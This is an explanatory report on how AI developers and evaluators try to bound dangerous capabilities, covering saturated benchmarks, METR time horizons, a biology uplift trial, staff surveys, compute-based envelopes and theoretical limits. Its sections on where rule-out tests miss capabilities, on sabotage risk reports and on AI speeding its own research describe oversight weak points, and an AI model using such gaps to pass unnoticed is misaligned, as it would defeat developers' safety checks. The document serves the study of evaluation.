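Necessity is often the harder premise to check, because it depends on how attackers work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 ruled out the company's higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons partly because the model still made critical errors in a trial with experts, and those errors led to unworkable protocols. But Anthropic called this conclusion less clear than it would like. It had a limited understanding of the attackers, the abilities that matter to them and the real-world risk those abilities create, partly because it lacked access to restricted information.

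Anthropic later narrowed its description of the threat from a model that could significantly help attackers to one that could substitute for scarce, world-leading specialists. The forum commentary *Claude Opus 4.8* objects that this assumes expertise is the only bottleneck that matters, and that a novel pathogen really requires it. The objection is logically sound. If a group already has a specialist but keeps failing for another reason, a model that removes that other obstacle adds to the danger without crossing the threshold.

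### When the model passes the test

A test is saturated when a model has nearly mastered it, or has passed the score below which the developer would have ruled the danger out. The developer can then no longer use the test to argue that the model can't carry out the dangerous project, though passing doesn't prove that it can, because the project may need other skills as well.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. A model that stayed below the marks Anthropic had set on shorter research tasks was clearly under the threshold. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had roughly reached those marks in February 2026. On one task, according to the forum post *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, the model made a program run 427 times faster. Anthropic equates a 300-fold improvement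 with about 40 hours of expert work. The model needed an experimental scaffold to reach 427 and achieved less than half that with the standard one, so a developer that tried only the standard scaffold would have recorded a score below the 300-fold mark.

The cybersecurity tests were saturated too. Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, given thirty attempts at each. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer use its current benchmarks to track progress in this area.

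Another commentary, *Claude Opus 4.6*, argues that if a model passes every test for a property, the developer should presume the model has it or find better tests. Anthropic instead judged by other means that the model was below the AI R&D-4 threshold, but still prepared the report on sabotage risks that the threshold would have required.

Better tests tend to cost more, because once a model passes tests of small parts of a dangerous project, the next test has to be closer to the whole project in length and difficulty.

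### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's time horizon comes from tasks of very different lengths, so that each model solves some and fails others. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. The model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes as a regression of success on the logarithm of task length. The curve can be written as

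p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

Here t is the length of the task and p is the probability that the model completes it. H is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which p is one half. The slope β determines how quickly the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. If β is 1, doubling the length of a task halves those odds.

Failures on long tasks keep the estimate of H down. Suppose a model completes three-quarters of the four-hour tasks. A steep curve with a horizon of 12 hours and a flatter curve with a horizon of 60 hours both fit this result.

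| Length of task | Success if H = 12 hours and β = 1 | Success if H = 60 hours and β = 0.41 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 84% |
| 4 hours | 75% | 75% |
| 16 hours | 43% | 63% |
| 64 hours | 16% | 49% |

The curves differ most on the longest tasks, so METR would need many of those to choose between them. With only five 16-hour tasks, the steep curve predicts about two successes and the flatter one about three, and chance could easily reverse that order. Repeated runs help less than new tasks, since GPT-5 had the same result every time on about two-thirds of the tasks near its horizon. The curves also differ on the one-hour tasks, but only by eight percentage points, and a few faulty tasks could cause a gap that size. If a model completed every task, the results would put no upper limit on H.

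Opus 4.6 reliably completed all but about a dozen tasks in METR's suite. METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% upper limit of about 60 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that the model's ability was hard to bound from above because it solved some of the hardest problems METR had.

METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to tokenfeed's *The benchmarks have blinked first*, and only five of METR's 228 tasks were long enough to test that range. Mythos Preview is the stronger model, yet its upper limit is slightly lower than Opus 4.6's, so these limits depend heavily on the test suite and the fit. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a safety policy set its danger threshold at 40 hours, neither result would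 rule out that its model had reached the threshold, although both headline figures are far below it.

Even a precisely measured horizon would not be an upper bound on what a model can do. On the steep curve in the table, a model with a 12-hour horizon completes a 60-hour task 17% of the time. In addition, METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work.

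Some errors make the horizon too high, which is safer for an upper bound than making it too low. METR's tasks are tidier than real work, and models do worse on messy tasks. The professionals whose completion times METR used also knew less about each task than someone doing it as part of their job, so they probably took longer.

### A randomised trial in a biology laboratory

A trial with human participants measures what people achieve with a model, so researchers don't have to infer it from the model's test scores. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a biology laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks. Together the tasks modelled reverse genetics, which means making a virus from its known genetic sequence.

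The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without language models. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were switched off. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

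The models may have helped despite this null result. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The upper end of this interval gives the bound. If the true rate without models is 6.6%, the upper end corresponds to a rate of about 17% with them, a possibility that a policymaker who read only the null result would miss.

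To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks after the trial. They estimate that the models multiplied success on a typical reverse-genetics task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper end matches that of the earlier interval only by coincidence, since the earlier one covers the full core sequence. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, so the models probably helped somewhat even though few people finished.

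The result is an upper bound of about 2.6 times, at 95% credibility. It applies to beginners with four hours of training in using language models, eight weeks in an equipped laboratory and access to the models of mid-2025, a fuller set of conditions than most rule-out claims come with.

The effect could be larger for other users. In the group with models, 40% of participants never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, errors that a more experienced user might have noticed. Participants could not study outside the sessions or ask anyone for help, whereas a determined attacker could do both. However, the researchers made the work easier than a real project by supplying the laboratory and materials and simplifying some steps. Hong and colleagues warn that their results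 may not suit a worst-case estimate, and that better tools or newer models could change the effect.

### Asking the staff

When Opus 4.6 saturated the research benchmarks, Anthropic relied mainly on general impressions of the model's work on long, complex tasks and on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed current or near-future scaffolds would let the model fully automate entry-level remote research or engineering jobs at the company.

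METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic arrived at this result. Five of the 16 employees at first gave answers that did not rule out the threshold. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but notes that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than in a survey. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk.

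The lowest answer employees could choose was a less than 50% chance that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. An employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 1%, so even a unanimous result could not establish that the chance was very low. The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers, since one table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

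Employees who use a model every day know a lot about how it fails, but their judgements varied widely. The Memo's *Special edition* (2026) quotes estimates from the system card that Opus 4.6 raised productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Some of the spread may reflect differences between jobs. But METR doubts, based on its earlier trials with programmers, that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work. It is especially sceptical when they have to estimate what better elicitation could get from a model they have hardly used, and an upper bound requires that estimate.

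METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied heavily on its own test results and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field. The evidence from public use did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model.

METR also questioned whether the danger requires full automation. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people chose the research direction, progress could still accelerate dramatically. This could happen even if the model cannot replace a researcher.

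### Rule-out claims in the autumn of 2026

Anthropic's current threshold for AI research is met if AI has doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, says that the company's internal measures do not show a sustained doubling due to AI. It adds that the model's research ability is at or slightly above that of Mythos 5.1 but still far from enough to replace the company's scientists and engineers, and that external test results are consistent with this assessment.

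For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as able to help with known weapons but not novel ones. Its results differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1, and it still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model. A persistent weakness is better evidence that a model lacks a capability than a similar average score is, if an attacker could not work around the weakness. On cybersecurity, the card's summary makes the weaker claim that Anthropic sees no indication that the model can develop novel offensive capabilities.

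Much of this reasoning relies on comparing a new model with an older one, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 begins its risk assessment by stating that the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5. With such a comparison, the developer doesn't have to repeat every expensive test, but the conclusion is only as sound as the older model's rating.

The claim about research pace soon became harder to maintain. In November, METR published an investigation of Anthropic's internal research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which includes a doubling. The comparison with Anthropic's threshold is inexact because METR attributed most, but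 not all, of the acceleration to AI.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors five days later that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that the model itself did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because a company's pace also depends on models it has not released. Like OpenAI with Astra, Anthropic stopped claiming an upper bound before it was ready to say that a current model had exceeded it.

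METR's investigation gives another reason for caution about staff estimates. Employees who used the strongest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while measured progress had not quite doubled. Faster individual work does not have to speed up the whole company equally, but a developer that used the employees' figure to estimate its research pace would be far off. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up the research.

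### What could replace the benchmarks

In early 2026, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity predicted that if progress continued at the same rate, by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's research and cybersecurity tests have become saturated, which supports the prediction, but these tests come from one company and cover only a few subjects.

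Longer tasks would help to restore the upper limit on time horizons, but they are expensive. The METR researcher calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. That is a small sum for a frontier developer, but the delay may matter more, because models could be able to do the tasks before the benchmark is finished. One outside contributor reports that creating a task of about 20 hours took less than 20 hours and was fairly easy, so some of the difficulty may come from how METR organises the process.

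Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* suggests that long reasoning tasks, games and very long software projects may still be hard enough to measure progress. To rule out a dangerous capability, a test must also measure a skill which that capability requires. A model that plays a long series of card games badly might still be able to help build a weapon. Very long software projects are more useful tests because a model that can't complete them probably can't automate software research.

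Researchers can also test models on problems that nobody has solved, such as open questions in mathematics. Models can't have memorised the answers, and researchers can give the same new problems to several models at once. Solving one would be strong evidence of ability, but a model that fails could still be dangerous, because human experts have failed at these problems too and many dangerous projects need only skills that those experts already have.

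Human trials measure the danger more directly, but they are slow. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, the same month Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Developers could run smaller trials more often, but the intervals would be wider and the upper limits higher.

Expert forecasts are much faster than human trials, and the laboratory trial provides one check on them. Biologists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without models and 27% with them, but the actual rates were 6.6% without and 5.2% with. They overestimated the models' help, which is the safer error for an upper bound, but a single study can't show that they would err in the same direction next time.

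A developer can also monitor the outcome it is worried about, as Anthropic does with its pace of research. This needs no proxy test, but it may reveal the problem only after it has begun. METR recommends also tracking earlier signs, such as changes in the efficiency of training methods and in research spending. Outside assessors with access to internal data could check all this evidence, but they would face the same saturated tests.

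The METR researcher adds that these proposals all assume the models are still below the danger threshold. If a model has the dangerous ability, an accurate test will not rule that ability out, however much the developer spends on testing. A developer therefore needs to decide in advance what it will do when it can no longer support a rule-out claim. Anthropic did some of this with Opus 4.6 when it prepared the sabotage report without first settling whether the model had crossed the threshold.

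## Ceilings inferred from training compute, model size and architecture

Tests that can still rule out a dangerous ability are becoming scarce and expensive, so a limit on a model's abilities that doesn't require testing the model would be valuable. Researchers have tried to derive such limits from a model's training compute, number of parameters and architecture.

### The capability envelope

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, drew capability envelopes from the scores of thousands of open-weight models. They took about 5,000 from public leaderboards and tested about 2,400 more themselves. Many of these are fine-tuned versions of the same few dozen base models. The researchers plotted each model's benchmark score against the compute used for its base model's pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a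 model learns to predict text. They then fitted a curve of this form:

score = y₀ + L·σ(a + β·log₁₀ C), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Here C is the pre-training compute in FLOP. The curve is S-shaped, rising from a floor near y₀ and levelling off near y₀ + L. The slope β cannot be negative, so more compute never lowers the ceiling.

Zhang and colleagues used an asymmetric penalty, the pinball loss, to put the curve near the top of the scores rather than through the middle, as ordinary curve-fitting would. A model above the curve adds 0.98 times its distance from the curve to the total penalty, and a model below adds 0.02 times its distance. Raising the curve by a small amount therefore lowers the penalty by 0.98 times that amount for each model above it and raises it by 0.02 times that amount for each model below. These effects balance when 2% of models are above the curve and 98% are below,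 which is why the result is called the 0.98 quantile.

The table shows the height of each envelope at 10²⁴ FLOP and how well the curves held for later models.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Envelope at 10²⁴ FLOP | Later models |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% | Exceeded the curve too often at first |
| BBH | Mixed reasoning problems | 70% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | 56% | Stable |
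| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 54% | Kept exceeding the curve |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | 54% | Stable |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Stable |

For this check, the researchers divided the leaderboard models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted each curve to one period and compared it with models from the next. On the four stable benchmarks, the share of later models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. That margin allows up to 4% of models to exceed the curve, twice the intended 2%. The check was also fairly easy to pass, since a flat line that ignored compute missed the intended share by only 3.6 points on average across all six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the curves.

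Zhang and colleagues then compared the leaderboard curves with their own sample of 2,400 models released between April 2024 and March 2026. The curves still lay above the best new scores on most benchmarks, and the main exceptions were in mathematics.

### Why the envelope is not a maximum

An attacker needs only one good model, so the models above the curve matter most for safety. The curve is drawn so that about 2% of models exceed it, and nothing limits how far. If fifty teams each fine-tune a base model, and each result has an independent 2% chance of exceeding the curve, the chance that at least one does is about 64%.

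Zhang and colleagues had good reasons not to use the highest score, which tends to rise with the number of models built and can depend on a single outlier. One version of Llama-3.2-1B scored 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next-best model from the same base scored 8%. The outlier's training may have included the test questions, though the researchers did not investigate. An evaluator who wants an upper bound has to find out whether such a score is genuine, although a company deciding how much compute to buy can ignore it.

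The researchers also say the true boundary could lie above their curve if a kind of model that is rare in their data scores higher with the same compute. They call the curve conservative because it is meant to show a score that a competent developer can reliably reach. A conservative curve for a safety limit would instead be too high.

The compute axis counts only pre-training compute, so a developer that spends heavily on reinforcement learning, or a user who pays for longer reasoning, can raise a model's score without changing the model's position on the axis.

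None of the six benchmarks tests a dangerous task. To draw an envelope for the payroll server task, someone would have to test many models on it with good elicitation. That might be affordable, since Zhang and colleagues chose models spread across the range of compute and recovered nearly the same curves at about 20% of the testing cost.

### How the bound ages

Zhang and colleagues also estimated ceilings from the number of parameters and the release date. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated ceiling rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the start and end of the data. If a regulator had exempted small models because they could not do mathematics, that reason would have stopped being true within a few years.

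Some of this rise probably came from extra compute, because developers began training small models on much more text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 13 billion parameters needs about 7.8 × 10²² FLOP for one trillion tokens and about 1.2 × 10²⁴ for 15 trillion. This would explain why the compute-based envelope for mathematics rose mainly at high compute and showed little sign of rising at lower compute.

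The rest is algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. It comes from better data, network designs and training methods. Published estimates put the yearly reduction at a factor of about 3, about 6, or 16 to 60. If the factor is r, a model trained two years from now with 10²⁴/r² FLOP will match one trained today with 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Yearly reduction | Compute that will match today's 10²⁴ FLOP in two years |
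|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP |
| 16 times | 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

Even at the slowest rate, developers will need only a ninth of the compute, and at the fastest they will need 1/3,600 of it. A fixed legal threshold, such as the 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU's AI Act, therefore misses more models of a given ability each year.

These rates seem to conflict with the four stable benchmarks, but most of the checks looked only about three months ahead. Three months of progress is equivalent to 1.3 times as much compute at a rate of 3 times a year, which would barely move a curve, and 2.8 times as much at 60 times a year. The comparison with models released up to March 2026 covers a longer period and is some evidence against the highest rates on those benchmarks. But many of those models were new versions of base models from 2024 or earlier,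 such as Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5, which could not benefit from later advances in pre-training.

Zhang and colleagues also checked their curves against the next period only at amounts of compute that appeared in both periods. The results therefore provide little evidence of how accurate the curves would be for a model trained with far more compute than any before it, the case a frontier developer would most like to predict.

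### Estimating a closed model's compute

An evaluator needs to know a model's training compute to place it on the envelope. For an open-weight model, the developer often publishes the number of parameters and training tokens, and multiplying their product by six gives an estimate of the operations used. For closed models, Epoch AI relies on information about the chips, the training time and the developer's public statements. It multiplies the number of chips by the peak speed of each, the fraction of that speed achieved in practice and the length of the training run.

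Suppose a company says it trained a model on 20,000 chips for about two months, and each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak for 60 days, the total is 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But if the run could have lasted 45 to 75 days at 30% to 50% of the peak, the total could be from 2.3 × 10²⁵ to 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For an upper bound, the evaluator should use the higher figure.

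Zhang and colleagues used Epoch AI's data to draw an envelope for closed models whose training compute is known. The S-shaped curve again worked well on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. On two mathematics benchmarks, frontier models with more training compute did not score higher, so compute gave no useful ceiling.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates the size of closed models from 2026, but not their training compute. Li asked the models about 1,400 facts, many of them obscure, and compared their scores with those of 93 open-weight models of known size. When Li tested the method on the open models, its typical error was a factor of about 1.5, but the 90% interval runs from about a third of the estimate to three times the estimate. Li estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters (interval 1.5 to 15.1 trillion) and that Claude Fable 5 has 3.5 trillion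 (interval 1.1 to 11.2 trillion).

An outsider would also need the number of training tokens to estimate training compute from these sizes. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so the outsider would need to know that fraction too.

Li's method can also badly underestimate a model's size. Its estimate for Claude Opus fell from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, which Li attributes to the later version refusing to answer more often, not to a smaller model. A model must be large enough to store the obscure facts it knows, but a large model may still give few correct answers. The method therefore gives a minimum size, while an upper bound on capability requires a maximum size.

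### How much a model can store

Limits on stored facts go out of date more slowly than limits on reasoning, because better training can help a small model reason but cannot help it work out the founding year of an obscure museum. Li cites research in which capability per parameter doubled about every 3.5 months, roughly an 11-fold increase per year. If factual knowledge had followed the same trend, scores on Li's questions would have risen by 1.29 percentage points a month for models of a given size. They rose by 0.13 points a month, which Li could not distinguish from zero.

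A parameter stored as a 16-bit number cannot hold more than 16 bits of information. This limit applies to every training method, but models in experiments store much less.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies whose information content they knew exactly. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter after about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100 exposures. Compressing the parameters to 8 bits each after training did not reduce the amount stored, but compressing them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

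In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so a model can only memorise them. They measured how many bits the trained model saved in encoding the strings, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. A test with random labels in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave just 0.78 bits per parameter.

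For a model with 120 billion parameters, about the size of the larger gpt-oss model, these figures imply the following totals.

| Basis | Bits per parameter | Total for 120 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.78 | 94 billion bits (12 gigabytes) |
| Invented biographies | 2 | 240 billion bits (30 gigabytes) |
| Random strings | 3.6 | 432 billion bits (54 gigabytes) |
| Certain limit for 16-bit parameters | 16 | 1,920 billion bits (240 gigabytes) |

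Only the last row is a proven limit. The others assume that measurements on small models still hold for much larger ones. The largest model Morris and colleagues trained in their experiments had 1.5 billion parameters, an eightieth of the size in the table.

All these totals are far too high to rule out dangerous knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. At 2 bits per parameter, the model has room for about 17 times as much. A 10,000-word manual for making a weapon takes up about 480,000 bits as plain text, so the model could store it in 240,000 parameters, or 0.0002% of the total.

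The certain limit proves that the model can't have memorised a terabyte of random passwords, but an intruder may need only one password, which the model could have memorised. A limit on stored facts also doesn't restrict what a model can look up with a web browser or work out from the facts it has.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A model's architecture limits how much it can compute in one pass. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that a transformer can solve only problems in the class TC⁰ in one pass.

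TC⁰ contains the problems that a certain kind of circuit can solve. Its gates are threshold gates, each of which checks whether at least (or at most) a set number of its inputs are 1. The number of gates may grow polynomially with the input's length, but the longest chain of gates from input to output must stay below a fixed length. A transformer fits this description because such a circuit can do each layer's sums and comparisons in a fixed number of steps, and a longer input doesn't add layers.

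The proof assumes that the network's numerical precision grows only logarithmically with input length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) proves the same limit for precision far higher than is practical.

The payroll task includes a problem that probably lies outside TC⁰. Given a list of which computers on a network can log in to which others, a model has to decide whether any chain of logins leads from an ordinary employee's laptop to the payroll server. Computer scientists call this problem directed graph connectivity. If TC⁰ is as limited as most of them believe, no transformer can answer correctly in one pass for every network of every size.

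The theorem doesn't show that the payroll server is safe. It applies only to inputs above some unspecified size. On a network of ten computers, the shortest chain has at most nine logins, which a model with dozens of layers might well find in one pass. The theorem also concerns only models that answer correctly on every input, whereas an intruder can succeed with a model that gives the right answer for half of all networks. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their proof does not cover a model that reads its own output, as every chatbot does.

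### How written reasoning and tools lift the limit

A model that writes out its reasoning passes each token back through the network, so it can record an intermediate result and build on it. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how the limit rises with the number of written tokens. Their results for an input of length n are as follows:

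| Tokens of reasoning | What a suitable transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
| About n | Simulate any machine with a fixed number of states |
| About n² | Decide whether a chain of logins exists |
| Any polynomial in n | Every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer, using one token for each step. The construction uses a slightly altered transformer and shows only that suitable parameters exist. Training might not find them, but an evaluator who wants an upper bound has to allow for the possibility that it would. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) also reports experiments in which transformers could solve three problems that require many sequential steps only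 when they wrote out intermediate steps.

Written reasoning still leaves an upper limit on what a model can compute. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) restates that a model using r tokens of reasoning on an input of n tokens cannot do more than a Turing machine could in about r² + n² steps, apart from smaller factors. AISI allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt on its simulated network. For inputs no longer than that, the limit is on the order of 10¹⁶ steps. Nobody has shown that breaking into a company takes close to that many steps.

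Tools raise the limit further. A model with a command line can write a short program that takes less than a second to find a chain of logins through thousands of computers. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*. A single transformer with fixed precision can't do arithmetic correctly on inputs of every length, even with written reasoning, but an agent that combines such transformers with a memory and simple tools can carry out any computation.

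The first of these results appears to contradict *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview that says transformers with unlimited written reasoning can simulate any Turing machine. The two make different assumptions. Qiao and colleagues use the same transformer, at the same precision, however long the input is, and argue that most earlier proofs used a different transformer for each maximum length.

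They also prove that, for a transformer with L layers, changing one token in an input of length n affects the output by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n. This bound eventually falls towards zero as n grows, so a model could in theory miss a crucial detail in a very long log file. But the bound only begins to fall once ln n exceeds L − 1. For a model with 36 layers, that happens at about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens, about 16 million times AISI's budget for one attempt.

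One theoretical limit holds however long a model reasons. *LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026), a preprint by a master's student, proves that a system can't tell two situations apart if it receives identical input in both. If two passwords are equally likely to open a company's payroll server, and the model has no other information, it will choose correctly half the time at best. It could find out which one works with a single login attempt, so this limit depends on whether the company lets the model try, not on the model's size or training.

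Limits that apply to every computer also apply to AI systems. If breaking an encryption scheme by brute force takes more operations than anyone can feasibly run, a language model can't do it that way either, though an intruder with a stolen password could get in without breaking the encryption.

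## How other fields set upper bounds

The limits that follow from a model's size and architecture are sound but too high to settle a safety decision. Engineers, toxicologists and cryptographers also have to specify a worst case they cannot observe. Each of their methods depends on an assumption and has failed at least once when that assumption was false.

### The most rain that can fall

The United States has more than 16,000 dams whose failure would probably kill people. For over 75 years, engineers have designed such dams to withstand the flood from the probable maximum precipitation (PMP), officially defined as the greatest depth of rain physically possible at a given place over a given area and length of time. The US National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024) explains how meteorologists calculate it.

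They start with a catalogue of extreme storms and decide which could have happened over the dam's catchment. They then scale up each storm's rainfall to allow for the moistest air possible there. If a storm dropped 500 mm of rain when the air held 50 mm of water, and the air over the catchment can hold up to 65 mm, the adjusted rainfall is 500 × 65/50, or 650 mm. After a correction for mountains, the PMP is essentially the largest adjusted figure.

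In 2017, Hurricane Harvey exceeded this maximum near Houston. *Hurricane Harvey Highlights the Challenge of Estimating Probable Maximum Precipitation* (Kao, DeNeale and Watson) reports that an average of 805 mm of rain fell over 5,000 square miles in three days, compared with an official PMP of 780 mm. Over 10,000 square miles, the average was 686 mm, compared with a PMP of 673 mm. The storm totals are observed rainfall, not adjusted upward for moisture.

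The calculation also requires a lot of judgement. In July 1942, 780 mm of rain fell in four and a half hours near Smethport, Pennsylvania, a world record measured with a mason jar. The PMP for much of the eastern United States depends heavily on how far away meteorologists think that storm could have happened. The National Academies report that several state studies arrived at values 20–60% below the federal ones, largely because they put tighter limits on where a few crucial storms could occur. Dam owners have an interest in these judgements because a lower PMP allows a smaller and cheaper spillway.

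The committee found no compelling physical or statistical argument that rainfall has an upper bound. It recommended redefining PMP as a depth of rain with "an extremely low annual probability of being exceeded" in a stated climate period. The old PMP values have, very roughly, between a one in 10,000 and a one in 10 million chance of being exceeded each year. Rainfall records cover only tens or hundreds of years, so the committee wants to estimate these probabilities from long simulations with detailed climate models.

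Under the new definition, somebody has to choose the probability. If every high-hazard dam met a standard of one in 10,000, about two dams a year would fail on average, and the committee thinks the public would probably not accept that. The old definition avoided this choice by treating the chance as zero. It still served engineers well, since floods beyond the design standard have very rarely destroyed a dam, according to the National Academies, perhaps because the moisture adjustment acts as a safety margin.

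PMP depends on a physical law that caps rainfall, and AI evaluators have no comparable law that gives a low enough cap. But they do make a judgement like the one about Smethport when they decide whether Naptime's effect on GPT-4 Turbo counts as evidence about a new model. In both cases, they have to judge how widely an extreme result applies.

The new definition is more useful to them than the old calculation. A developer could likewise state a probability of success instead of "cannot", and give the date of the scaffolds it tested instead of a climate period. US law, in a section called *Improving probable maximum precipitation estimates*, provides for a plan to update these estimates at least every ten years, but a bound on an AI system would need an update every few months.

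### The fastest possible 100 metres

Sprint times seem well suited to a fitted endpoint, the finite limit that extreme-value theory gives when a distribution's tail has the right shape. Thousands of athletes run the same distance under the same rules, and nearly all try their hardest. John Einmahl, a statistician at Tilburg University, has estimated the limit for men four times with colleagues.

| Data used | Estimated limit |
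|---|---|
| 970 personal bests, up to 2005 | 9.29 seconds |
| Personal bests from 1991 to June 2008 | 9.51 seconds |
| 1,034 personal bests from 1991 to July 2012 | 9.36 seconds |
| 25,244 times by 5,618 men from 1991 to 2023 | 9.56 seconds |

Tilburg University announced the first estimate of the ultimate 100-meter record. The second comes from *Ultimate 100m world records through extreme-value theory*, and the third from *UvT-econometricians* (2012), a report in the university's newspaper, Univers. *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records* (Einmahl and He, 2025) gives the latest. Usain Bolt's world record has stood at 9.58 seconds since 2009.

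The estimates moved both up and down as the data grew. Einmahl and He also give a more cautious limit of 9.49 seconds, at 95% confidence, and both 9.29 and 9.36 are faster than that. They got a tighter estimate partly by using up to five yearly bests from each athlete instead of one. They also allowed for differences between athletes, since a few people run most of the fastest times. This reduced the variance of the estimate by about 35%. Even so, they have only 50% confidence in 9.56 as a limit, so an athlete could well beat it.

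The women's times provide a small test of the method. Einmahl and He estimated a limit of 10.34 seconds from data in which the fastest time was 10.54. Florence Griffith Joyner ran 10.49 in 1988, before the data begin, so her record is faster than any time they used but still within their estimated limit.

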